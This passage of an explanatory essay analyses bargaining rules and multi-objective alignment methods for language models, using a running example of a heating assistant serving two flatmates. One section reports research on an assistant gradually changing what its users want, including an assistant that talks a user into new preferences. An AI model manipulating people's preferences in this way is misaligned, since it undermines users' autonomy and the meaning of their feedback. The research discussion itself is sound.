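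Kapeller and Steinerberger also let the parties go to court as often as they like, over one item after another, until the disagreement point reaches the frontier. They regard the average end point as the least that each party should accept, since either could get it by refusing to cooperate. With the same frontier and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the average is about (0.6, 0.63). The KS solution of (0.667, 0.667) gives both parties more, whereas the Nash solution of (1, 0.5) gives the second party less. They found no case in which KS gives either party less than the average, but they have not proved that none exists. The argument also assumes that courts are free to use and completely random. It is weak for an AI whose designer sets the disagreement point once, and stronger for one that revises it after every dispute.

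### A frontier that grows all at once

Suppose the assistant has only two heating programmes, worth (6, 4) and (6, 2). The first dominates the second, so the frontier is the single point (6, 4). If Ana's utility from the second programme rises by 0.01, making it worth (6.01, 2), the first no longer dominates it, and the frontier gains a point about 2 units away. If lotteries between the two programmes are allowed, they are all on the frontier too, so it grows from a point to a line about 2 units long.

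The chosen outcome hardly moves. The Nash product is 24 at (6, 4) and about 12 at (6.01, 2), so the Nash solution stays where it was. The KS solution moves by less than 0.01. Mathijs Jansen and Stef Tijs studied the continuity of bargaining solutions in 1983. In this case, the Nash solution is stable because the rule maximises a continuous score over the whole feasible set, which has barely changed. The frontier changes a great deal because even a tiny advantage for one person can stop a point from being dominated. A new frontier point that appears in this way is always almost dominated, so a rule that weighs the sizes of gains and losses is unlikely to choose it.

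A frontier is therefore a poor menu to show users if the underlying numbers are uncertain. In this example, a menu of undominated programmes would have one entry on Monday and two on Tuesday, and Ben could reasonably ask why the second was there.

Some rules do jump to a distant outcome when the feasible set barely changes. Imai's repair of the KS solution for three or more parties can do this because it maximizes the smallest share first. In the earlier film example, it selects a coin toss worth (0.5, 0.5, 1) to Ana, Ben and Cara. Adding a third film worth 0.5 to each of them changes nothing, because the coin toss dominates it. But if the third film is worth 0.51 to each, it raises the smallest share from 0.5 to 0.51, so Imai's rule selects it and Cara drops from 1 to 0.51. The Nash solution stays with the coin toss, which has a product of 0.25 against 0.13 for the third film.

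### More parties, fewer comparisons

One option dominates another only if no party prefers the other, so dominance becomes rarer as the number of parties grows. Suppose an AI has 100 options, and every party's utility for every option is an independent random number. Without lotteries, we can calculate the expected number of options left after the AI removes the dominated ones.

If Ana and Ben rank 100 options independently and at random, Ana's tenth choice is undominated only if Ben prefers it to all nine of her higher choices, which has a probability of 1/10. Her kth choice is likewise undominated with probability 1/k, so the expected number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With ten people, the probability that all ten prefer one given option to another is 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the 99 other options dominates a given option is therefore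 at most 99/1,024, or 9.7%, so on average at least 90 of the 100 options are undominated.

| Number of parties | Expected number of undominated options out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | at least 90.3 |

Real people's preferences are not independent. If everybody agreed, only one option would remain, however large the group, and if two people wanted exactly opposite things, all 100 would remain. Allowing lotteries would also remove some of the options in the table. Still, removing dominated options may discard 95 options for a couple but hardly any for a committee, which leaves the aggregation rule to choose among nearly all of them.

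Engineers have the same problem when a design has to meet many goals. Gaudrie, le Riche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part*, report that the number of undominated designs rises with the number of objectives. About a hundred computer experiments are too few to find the whole frontier accurately, so they suggest looking only for its well-balanced middle, because they consider the extremes of little use in practice. This may be a sensible default for aircraft wings. When each objective is a person's preferences, deciding that the middle is best involves a judgement about fairness that has to be made before the search.

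A newcomer can make any option undominated by liking it best. Suppose Cara moves in with Ana and Ben and cares only about the energy bill. Leaving the heating off was the worst option for both Ana and Ben, but it is now on the frontier because Cara likes it best.

Adding Cara can also change the bargaining outcome sharply. If she prefers every heating programme to no heating by 0.01, the Nash solution still gives Ana and Ben (7, 3.5). If each programme is instead worth −0.01 to her, any of them would leave her below the disagreement point, so the heating stays off and Ana and Ben get (0, 0). A change of 0.02 in Cara's utility has given her a veto. She cannot gain from any programme, so the continuity results, which assume that every party can gain from a deal, don't apply.

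The sum is the steadier rule in this case, because Cara's loss would lower the total by only 0.01. The Nash rule doesn't compare units between people, so it provides no way to distinguish a slight inconvenience from a serious harm. In a household, the others could pay Cara a little towards the bill. When an AI serves thousands of people, somebody will nearly always lose slightly, so the AI needs either a way to compensate those people or a disagreement point that doesn't give each of them a veto.

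### When people become more willing to gamble

The frontier also depends on people's attitudes to risk, because a lottery can dominate an option that no single alternative dominates. In *The comparative statics of dominance*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2026) ask which changes in preferences enlarge or shrink the frontier whatever the options are. They start from a finite list of options and remove each one that a lottery over the list dominates.

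Here, someone becomes less risk-averse if they still prefer a lottery to a sure option whenever they did before, and perhaps in other cases too. If everybody becomes less risk-averse, the frontier can't gain any options, because every lottery that dominated an option before still does. Conversely, the frontier can't lose any options if everybody becomes more risk-averse. The harder part of the theorem is that no other changes have guaranteed effects, apart from degenerate cases. In one such case, everybody becomes indifferent between all options, which puts every option on the frontier.

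Greater caution about risk can add options to the frontier. If three options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.9, 4.9) to two people, a coin toss between the first two is worth an average of 5 to each person, so it dominates the third. If both people become cautious enough to prefer a certain 4.9 to an even chance of 10 or 0, the third option joins the frontier. When the AI can't use lotteries, attitudes to risk don't affect the frontier, because it depends only on how each person ranks the options.

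The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and the effect on the household can be sudden. Ana was originally indifferent between B and an 80% chance of A with C otherwise, and Ben between B and a 43% chance of C with A otherwise. Suppose both become more willing to gamble, and the figures fall to 72% for her and 29% for him. B is still on the frontier, because any lottery between A and C that Ana likes at least as well as B gives Ben at most a 28% chance of C, and he needs 29%. The Nash solution is B about 70% of the time and C about 30%.

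If Ben's figure falls from 29% to 27%, a lottery with a 72.5% chance of A and a 27.5% chance of C is better than B for both, so B drops off the frontier. The Nash solution becomes a coin toss between A and C. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ana's expected utility falls from 0.507 to 0.5 and Ben's stays at 0.5, but the chance of heating the flat all evening rises from zero to 50%. The Nash solution is continuous in the expected utilities it gives people, but what actually happens to them can still change a lot.

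Curello and colleagues deny that the frontier is guaranteed to shrink when people's interests become more alike, but their result covers every subgroup as well as the whole population. For example, if Ana came to care about Ben's utility as much as her own, her favourite programme would change from A to B, so the frontier for Ana alone would gain B.

For a fixed group, the natural expectation is often right. Suppose Ana and Ben each add half of the other's utility to their own, assuming their units are comparable. Options A, B and C are then worth (10, 5), (9.5, 7) and (3.5, 7), so B now dominates C and the frontier shrinks. In general, if one option is at least as good as another for everybody, it still is when everybody also counts some of the others' gains. The negative result matters mostly to a designer who doesn't yet know whose preferences the AI will serve.

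### Stable probabilities and unstable answers

Language model training usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which turns a sharp switch between two responses into a gradual shift in their probabilities. Suppose the reference policy runs A, B and C equally often, and the trained policy multiplies each probability by e^(score/τ) before rescaling, where the score is the weighted sum and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, raising Ana's weight from 0.33 to 0.34 raises the probability of B from 43% to 46%. With τ = 0.01, the same change raises it from 2% to nearly 100%. The stronger penalty makes the policy steadier, but it also makes the assistant run A more than a tenth of the time, a result that no rule with lotteries and equal weights produced.

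Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, prove a stability theorem for a more elaborate method of this kind. In test-time alignment, developers leave the trained model unchanged and use reward models to steer it while it writes. The method treats each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a player in a game. For every candidate *token* (a word or piece of a word), each player offers an incentive between zero and its objective's weighted reward. A player gains when the model favours tokens with high rewards, but the incentives it offers count against it. The model then multiplies its original probabilities by e^(total incentive/τ) and rescales them.

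The theorem states that small changes in the rewards, or in the logarithms of the original probabilities, change the game's equilibrium probabilities at most in proportion. It rests on two conditions. One is an assumption that the change doesn't alter which incentives are at zero, which are at their upper limit and which lie between. This excludes the places where the response changes abruptly, like the corner in the divorce example. The other condition is that

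τ > 2N²JR / (p(1 − (N − 1)p)),

where N is the number of candidate tokens, J the number of objectives, and p a probability that every candidate reaches in equilibrium. R is an upper limit on the distance between any objective's weighted rewards and the incentives it offers.

This second condition is very demanding. In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues used 50 candidate tokens, two objectives and τ = 0.1. With 50 tokens, p(1 − 49p) is at most 1/196, so τ has to be more than 1.9 million times R. At τ = 0.1, R would have to be below about 0.00000005, which means the objectives offer almost exactly their full weighted rewards. Chen and colleagues describe the dependence on N as a conservative worst case, so the method may well be stable under ordinary conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish stability for the settings they tested.

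Answers can also change a lot when the probabilities barely change. In the experiments the model always chose the most probable token, a procedure called *greedy decoding*. If two tokens have probabilities of 40.1% and 39.9%, a tiny change can reverse their order, and since each token affects all the later ones, the rest of the answer may be quite different. Greedy decoding therefore brings back the kind of jump that the penalty had removed. Sampling from the probabilities avoids this jump, but answers then vary from one run to the next even when the probabilities stay the same.

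### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant that controls the heating every evening may itself affect how warm Ana and Ben like their flat to be. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that most work on AI alignment wrongly treats preferences as fixed targets. They review research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak at first. They also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions they expressed. Expressed emotions are not settled preferences, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how an assistant could affect people's wishes over several years.

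A slight influence on preferences can have large effects when the aggregation rule responds to it. Suppose each evening of B raises Ben's utility for B by 0.01, because he gets used to the warmth, and each evening of C lowers it by 0.07, because it reminds him of what he is missing. The assistant recalculates the Nash solution every day and runs B with probability 3.5/(7 − b), where b is Ben's current utility for B. If b is 3, this probability is 7/8, so on average there are seven evenings of B for each evening of C, and the two effects cancel.

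If b starts at 3.1, the assistant runs B slightly more often, and b tends to rise. Once b reaches 3.5, the assistant stops running C. If b starts at 2.9, it tends to fall. Once it is below 1.4, lotteries between A and C dominate B, and the assistant tosses a coin between A and C. Two households that begin almost alike can therefore end up with no programme in common. Ben's expected utility under the Nash solution stays at exactly 3.5 as b falls, and as b rises until it passes 3.5, so someone monitoring only that number would not notice the change.

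It is hard to say which of these developments is bad for Ben. If he ends up with B every evening, he gets 3 by his original preferences, which is less than the 3.5 he was promised, but more than 3.5 by his later preferences. The bargaining solutions don't resolve this, because they take one utility function per party as given.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a framework by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI's actions can change people's preferences. Common training methods favour preferences from different times. Imitation learning favours those people had when they gave demonstrations, while RLHF favours those they have after interacting with the system. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious criterion that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and in realistic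 cases it may be the only policy that does. This resembles the problem with large groups, because each of the person's possible later selves adds another veto.

Kanwal and Tran would rather let the AI influence preferences within limits. One proposed limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. Another is that the person, looking back with the preferences they have at the end, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Each limit contains a tolerance that somebody has to set, and the proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments. The looking-back test is not enough on its own, because an assistant that had talked Ben into loving warm evenings would pass it easily, so Kanwal and Tran also want separate protection against manipulation.

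## How is a compromise computed for a trained AI system?

Ana and Ben's assistant has only three heating programmes, so ordinary software can find the compromise directly by solving for the probabilities of A, B and C. For the KS solution, the solver maximises a number t such that Ana's expected utility is at least 10t and Ben's is at least 7t. For the Nash solution, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of their gains, which is a smooth function with a single peak.

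A language model has too many possible answers for developers to set the probability of each one separately. They can change the model's policy only by adjusting its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Methods for adjusting the parameters assume that the parties' utilities are already known, since learning them from feedback is a separate problem.

### One policy or a menu

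A method can produce either one compromise policy or a set of policies spread along the frontier. A set is useful when somebody will choose the trade-off later. A user might move a slider between brief and thorough answers, or a household might want to see the possible trade-offs before it agrees on weights. A set is also useful when each person can have a separate policy.

Ana and Ben can't keep one living room at two temperatures, so they need a single policy. If they have already agreed on a rule for choosing it, computing the rest of the frontier is mostly wasted effort. If they haven't, a menu of policies shows them what they would lose with each concession, but they still have to choose one.

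### Weighted sums and the points they miss

The simplest method is *linear scalarisation*. The developer sets a weight for each reward, adds up the weighted rewards and trains the model on the total, as in ordinary RLHF. The developer can repeat this with other weights to get a menu of models.

As Ana's weight rises, the programme with the highest weighted sum jumps from C to B to A, so nine training runs with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 would produce only those three programmes. They would not produce the Nash and KS lotteries, whose weighted sums can at best equal those of B and C.

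Without lotteries, a weighted sum can be unable to select a programme that no other programme dominates. Suppose programme F keeps the flat mild all evening and is worth (5, 4). No other programme dominates it. If Ana's weight is s, F scores 4 + s, B scores 3 + 5s and C scores 7 − 7s. F beats B only if s is below 0.25 and beats C only if s is above 0.375, so no weights select it. On a graph, F lies below the straight line joining B and C, so a line of equal weighted score moving in from outside always reaches B or C first.

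If lotteries are available, this is no loss, because running B with probability 5/8 and C otherwise gives (5, 4.5), which is better than F for both. But a developer may not want to choose at random between two finished models, since the assistant's behaviour would then vary from one conversation to the next.

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* can select F. It measures how far each party falls short of the ideal point, here (10, 7), multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and minimises the largest result. F leaves Ana 5 short and Ben 3 short. With weights of 3/8 for Ana and 5/8 for Ben, both weighted shortfalls are 1.875, while the largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 for B, 3.75 for C and about 4.4 for A. Every point on the frontier, including any in a dent, is best or tied for best under some such weights.

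If we divide each party's shortfall by their largest possible gain, minimising the largest result is the same as maximising the smallest share of possible gain, so with lotteries we get the KS solution. If we weight the shortfalls equally instead, we get *minimax regret*, which for Ana and Ben is about (6.67, 3.67), leaving each of them 3.33 short. That answer depends on the units, so tripling Ben's numbers moves it to (4, 5) on his old scale.

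The method is harder to train with than a sum because only the party with the largest weighted shortfall affects each update, and that party can change from one update to the next. Ties can also leave a dominated outcome in first place, but adding a very small weighted sum to the score prevents this.

### Steps that help everybody

Training changes the parameters in many small steps, so a developer can also look for a compromise at each step. The *gradient* of a party's utility points in the direction of parameter change that raises that utility fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

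Suppose the assistant controls only the early-evening and late-evening temperatures. At the current settings, raising the early temperature by one degree adds 3 to Ana's utility and subtracts 0.6 from Ben's. Lowering the late temperature by one degree adds 0.8 to Ben's utility and doesn't affect Ana's. A small step in the direction of the summed gradients favours Ana so heavily that Ben's utility falls.

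The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) avoids this. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using non-negative weights that add up to 1 (He and Maghsudi, 2025, *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*). If its length is above zero, a small step along this average improves every objective.

| How to choose the step | Early: warmer by | Late: cooler by | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
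|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.85 | −0.32 |
| MGDA | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Nash bargain | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

All three steps have the same length, and the gains are rates that hold for very small steps. MGDA's gains are equal because its step maximises the smallest gain. It therefore applies the egalitarian rule to each update, which relies on comparing Ana's units with Ben's.

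If the shortest average has length zero, then to a first approximation no small step helps everybody, so MGDA stops and the policy is called *Pareto stationary*. Every Pareto-optimal policy is stationary if its parameters can move in any direction, but so are many bad policies. For example, if Ana's utility is at its lowest point, her gradient is zero. An average that puts all the weight on her is then also zero, so the policy counts as stationary even if a larger change would make both people much better off. Stationarity with positive weights guarantees optimality when every utility is a concave function of the parameters, but the utilities that large neural networks produce generally aren't concave.

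### A Nash bargain at every step

The last row of the table comes from Nash-MTL, a method for training one model on several tasks. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues developed it in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022). Each task is a party in a bargain over the model's next update. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) defines the feasible set as all updates up to a fixed length, a task's utility as the rate at which the update improves it, and the disagreement point as no update.

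The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients, where each task's weight is one divided by its gain from the step. The method then rescales the step to the permitted length. With two parties, the step points halfway between the two gradients, regardless of their lengths. Ana and Ben each get 44.7% of their maximum possible gain from a step of that length. The KS solution would choose the same step, because the two-party problem is symmetric once we rescale the utilities.

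The method assumes that no gradient is a combination of the others unless the model is already Pareto stationary. Navon and colleagues derived convergence guarantees and reported state-of-the-art results on several multi-task benchmarks. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* later adapted the idea by giving tasks unequal weights, and *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) adapted it by treating specialised parts of a neural network as the bargainers.

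A series of fair steps can still produce an unfair result. Suppose training starts from an assistant that runs C six evenings in seven and otherwise leaves the heating off, which is worth 0 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Every small step helps both people, so Ben never drops below 6. On the frontier, Ana can then have at most 2, compared with 7 under the Nash solution measured from no heating. Each step uses the previous step's policy as its disagreement point, so any advantage in the starting policy persists. If training started from A, the assistant's policy would never change.

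### Combining finished models

Another approach trains a separate copy of the model for each objective and combines the copies afterwards. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed *rewarded soups*, which take a weighted average of the copies' parameters. Two training runs then give a range of compromises between two objectives, because changing the mix from 50:50 to 30:70 requires only a new average. The method was an early way to produce such a range with little compute, and newer methods often use it as a baseline. But averaging parameters doesn't average utilities, so the mixtures aren't guaranteed to lie on the frontier.

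MOD, which Ruizhe Shi and colleagues published in 2024, combines the copies' probabilities instead. It raises each copy's probability for a response to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. Xiong and Singh explain why this works for weighted sums. With an RLHF penalty of strength β, training on a reward r multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by e^(r/β), as in the earlier heating example. Combining the policies this way adds their weighted rewards in the exponent, which gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum is meant to produce.

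For example, suppose β is 5 and the reference policy runs A, B and C equally often. A copy trained for Ana runs them 55%, 37% and 7.5% of the time, and a copy trained for Ben runs them 15%, 26% and 59% of the time. The combined policy runs them 35%, 39% and 26% of the time, so B is the most likely programme. Choosing at random between the two copies would make B the least likely, at 32%. The combined policy is worth about 6.6 to Ana and 3.0 to Ben, which is still well inside the frontier because the penalty is strong.

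### Reaching a curved target with weighted sums

MOD works only for sums, because the logarithm of a product or a minimum doesn't split up in this way. Xiong and Singh avoid this problem by turning a power mean into a series of weighted sums. Their target set contains the reward combinations with a high enough score. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in this set that is nearest to the average result so far. The direction towards that point gives the weights for the next weighted sum. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

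We can follow this with Ana and Ben, ignoring the penalty. Let the target be a product of at least 24.5.

1. With equal weights, the first round selects B, worth (8, 3).
2. The nearest point in the target set lies mostly in Ben's direction, so he gets about 72% of the weight and the second round selects C. The average is now (4, 5).
3. In each of the next six rounds, Ana's weight is between 1/3 and 0.6, so the algorithm selects B. The average moves through (6, 4) after four rounds and reaches (7, 3.5) after eight.

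Seven rounds of B and one of C give exactly the Nash lottery, although no single weighted sum could pick it out. The example is convenient because we already knew the best attainable product. If the developer sets the target too high, the algorithm minimises the straight-line distance to it, a distance that depends on the units of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

Xiong and Singh prove that the policy's distance from the target approaches the smallest possible value as the data and the number of rounds increase. In the version for a fixed dataset, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and another in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, provided the comparisons cover enough kinds of response. Their experiments used a version that needs less computation but lacks this guarantee. It averages the directions and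 ran for seven rounds. They started from Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and used rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour.

With a power of p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 for rewarded soups, 0.103 for MOD and 1.314 for training directly on the combined reward. On harmlessness and humour, the gap between the method and MOD was much smaller, and MOD did slightly better for one of the five sets of weights.

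The paper also compares the method with *max-min RLHF*, which trains for the worst-scoring objective. On harmlessness and humour, the method's lower score was 1.097 and the baseline's was 1.146, so the baseline did better by the paper's own criterion. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the method's lower score was 0.034, against −0.135 for the baseline. When two groups had different targets, the method came closer to satisfying both in seven of ten comparisons with a max-min variant. These results are mixed, but useful for a method that needs no retraining when the weights change.

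### Discounting the losses

Two recent methods change how training treats a response that one party likes and another dislikes. Training uses the response's *advantage* for each objective, which is how much better it scores than expected. Suppose a response has an advantage of 2 for Ana and −3 for Ben. If each has a weight of 0.5, the weighted total is −0.5, so ordinary training makes the response less likely.

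PAMA, a method by He and Maghsudi, replaces negative advantages with zero and then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. In this case, Ben's advantage is set to zero and gets all the weight, so the response has no effect. If his advantage had been 1, the combined advantage would have been 1. PAMA therefore reinforces a response only as much as it helps the objective it helps least.

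PAMA is designed to be faster than MGDA, which compares gradients that have one entry for every parameter. With 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters, that comparison takes about a trillion operations at each update, whereas choosing PAMA's weights takes about 10 operations. The rest of the training takes about as much computation as it would with one reward.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the loss is smooth, the steps are small enough and the rewards are bounded. The proof applies to the modified objectives, in which a response Ben hates counts the same as one he finds average. Training can therefore converge while the assistant still gives answers Ben would like it to give less often.

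The tests of PAMA used models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. They paired answer length with positive film reviews, humour or harmlessness, and compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a faster version of MGDA. PAMA scored better overall in each setting, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model the MGDA baseline got worse at both humour and length. Answer length is a weak test of whether a method can reconcile people's conflicting preferences, although it is easy to measure.

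*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Pareto-Lenient Consensus*, which is nearly the opposite of PAMA. It uses a weighted sum but shrinks a party's loss when the others gain. With two parties, it multiplies the loss by 2/(1 + e^(S/τ)), where S is the other party's gain and τ is a setting. If τ is 1, Ben's loss of 3 shrinks to 0.72. The total is then positive, at 0.64, so training makes the response more likely.

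Tan and colleagues argue that strict methods get stuck because reaching a much better policy can require one objective to get worse for a while. They show that the discount can restore movement where the ordinary gradients cancel, and that the adjusted updates eventually shrink to zero under their assumptions. Neither result shows that the final policy is on the frontier. They also define a trap as a stationary point from which the other objectives could gain substantially if one got worse. Points on a frontier often have this property, so the definition can count a good compromise as a trap. It would count the Nash solution as one, for example, because Ana would gain by moving to B.

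They tested the method on Llama 3.1 models and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to score the answers. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the larger model averaged 7.49 with the method. GAPO, which is based on MGDA, averaged 7.03. RiC, which puts the desired rewards in the prompt, averaged 6.49, and rewarded soups averaged 6.18.

They also compared menus by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy on the menu matches or beats. For Ana and Ben's original three programmes this is 24, and adding F raises it to 29. On a second dataset, Pareto-Lenient Consensus had a hypervolume about 31.7% larger than RiC's. Removing the discount lowered the rewards during training, which suggests the discount itself helped.

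Setting τ to 0.01 or 0.05 gave the best results. At 0.05, a gain of only 0.3 for Ana would outweigh a loss of 3 for Ben. That risk may be reasonable when the trade-off is a temporary loss of humour for more helpfulness, but Ben would have good reason to object to his loss.

### The KS share as a training objective

Han and colleagues turn the KS solution into a training objective. For groups of people who share a prediction model, the terms correspond as follows.

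| Bargaining | Learning |
|---|---|
| Party | Group |
| Utility | Minus the model's average error on the group |
| Disagreement point | Errors of a simple baseline model |
| Ideal point | Errors of the best model for each group separately |
| Feasible set | All combinations of errors that the allowed models can produce |

For each group, *relative improvement* is the reduction in error from the baseline, divided by the largest reduction that any allowed model could achieve for that group. Training maximises the smallest relative improvement among the groups. This is exactly the KS solution when there are two groups, and when there are more than two, the researchers use Imai's version to break ties.

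Their main example predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, using the 2018 American Community Survey. The baseline predicts the average income for everybody. Using age could reduce the error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

Minimax regret gives white workers a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%, so the model is worse for white workers than ignoring age would be. If the largest possible improvement is set at 1 for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, the white group ends 1.74 short of its best and the non-white group 1.8 short. The method has roughly equalised the shortfalls, as it should, but 1.74 is more than the white group had to gain. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gives both groups 57%.

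The compromise can't leave any group worse off than under the baseline if the baseline is one of the allowed models. Choosing the baseline would give every group a share of 0%, so the highest achievable minimum share is never negative. This protection applies to each group's average error, so some individuals may still get worse predictions.

North Dakota is an extreme case but not an isolated one. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and division by race or sex. In 26% of them, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

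The theory requires a frontier without dents. The conditions described earlier, a convex loss and a suitable convex set of parameters, guarantee this if the loss is also continuous and is bounded, for all the allowed models, by a single function with a finite average. A similar result covers convex sets of functions that have no fixed list of parameters. The main idea is that a developer can average two models' parameters instead of tossing a coin to choose between them. Convexity ensures that the averaged model's error on each group is no higher than the coin toss's average error. With two groups, the researchers could therefore trace the frontier by linear scalarisation, using 10,001 weights. If the loss is also strictly convex, only one model achieves the best smallest share.

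They also show that, under standard conditions on the models and the loss, the smallest share falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times 1/(Δ√n) with high probability, where n is the size of the smallest group's sample and Δ is the smallest improvement available to any group. Quadrupling n halves this bound. But Δ is small if any group has little to gain, so the guarantee is weakest when the groups differ as much as they do in North Dakota.

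The baseline has to be chosen separately from the bargaining solution. Han and colleagues advise against using a model that is already a compromise, because a group that does well under it would have no reason to negotiate. They leave open how to compute Imai's version efficiently for many groups, and how far the theory extends to models with more parameters than the data can determine.

### When the objectives are people

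Apart from Han and colleagues' groups, the parties in these experiments were mostly tasks or qualities such as helpfulness and humour. A developer can give humour a weight of zero without wronging anyone, and can adjust the weights until the answers look good. But if the weights belong to Ana and Ben, adjusting them changes how much each person counts.

Multiplying a humour score by three is a harmless experiment, but multiplying Ben's utilities by three gives him more influence in a weighted sum. It also changes the results of MGDA, PAMA, Pareto-Lenient Consensus and methods based on the distance to a target set. It doesn't change Nash-MTL's steps or Han and colleagues' relative improvements, so I would start with one of these two methods when nobody can justify comparing different people's units.

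Xiong and Singh consider groups of people, but the groups can differ only in how they combine the same rewards, so everyone has to agree on how harmless or funny an answer is. Ana and Ben disagree about whether a warm room is good at all, so each would need a separate reward. Rewarded soups and MOD would then need a separate model for every person, which is feasible for a couple but not for a city.

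Methods that require each step to help everybody have the opposite problem. If two users want opposite answers to a political question, their gradients may cancel exactly, making the model Pareto stationary before training begins. The model then keeps giving its original answer, even if that answer entirely favors one user.

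## What can an AI do when it knows the preferences only in part?

The training methods described so far need a utility function for each party. Developers usually have only a limited number of comparisons between pairs of responses, often with no record of who made each one.

### What pooling destroys

When Ana and Ben each labelled every pair once, the reward model gave all three programmes the same score. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe the same problem in a larger population. Half of it assigns options A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. Equal scores don't show that B is the compromise, and chance variation in the data may make A or C score highest, though choosing either gives half the population a reward of 0. The data would look the same if nobody cared about the choice and everybody answered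 at random, but then choosing A would do no harm.

If the developers record which half each answer came from, they can estimate two reward functions. The Nash and egalitarian rules then choose B, provided the AI can't use lotteries. With lotteries, a coin toss between A and C ties with B, because it also gives everyone an expected reward of 1/2. The utilitarian rule ranks the options equally even with the labels, because the rewards of every option add up to the same total.

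Pooling loses less information when people answer inconsistently. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities are on scales from 0 to 1, and each picks a programme 73% of the time when it is worth 0.2 more to them than the alternative, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict for fairly decisive people. Over many answers, B beats A in 58% of the pooled comparisons and beats C in 52%. Ana prefers A to B only mildly, so she often picks B, while Ben rarely picks A. Her inconsistency shows that she has less at stake than Ben. If both always picked the programme they liked better, every pair would split evenly again.

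### How a reward model counts wins

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the link between reward models and the Borda rule holds for any *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects the annotators' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering.

This happens because training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. The fit is best when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, a response with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses by how often they win. How much people cared about each win affects the scores only if it changed the answers.

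Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant raises utility by 10 for the 20% of users who need the information and lowers it by 1 for the others. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The researchers prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

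The paper also shows that pooling does rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. These assumptions may hold for random errors of judgement, but they fail for Ana and Ben, because the one who likes A more than average likes C less than average.

A fitted reward can even contradict a preference that everybody shares. Suppose a reward model gives heating settings a fixed number of points per degree of warmth and per decibel of quiet. Everyone likes quiet, but cares more about a tenth of a degree than about a decibel, and 60% of people like warmth while 40% like it cool. Annotators compare three settings equally often:

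- the usual one;
- one that is a degree warmer and just as loud;
- one that is a tenth of a degree cooler and a decibel quieter.

The warmer setting wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the quieter setting wins 40% of its comparisons with the usual one. The best fit adds about 0.27 points for each extra degree and subtracts about 0.24 for each decibel of noise removed. At that rate, a tenth of a degree is too small to explain the quieter setting's losses, so the fit explains them by penalising quiet. The model now gives the louder of two equally warm settings a higher score, though nobody prefers it. Direct comparisons of equally warm settings would correct the mistake, but developers use reward models to score responses that nobody has compared. According to Zhong and colleagues, Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard ways of fitting rewards can violate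 natural conditions on collective choice.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the damage. A training method's *distortion* is the highest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy that the method produces. If it is 3, people may get only a third of what they could have had on average. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks x over y with probability

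1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where a higher β means more consistent answers.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

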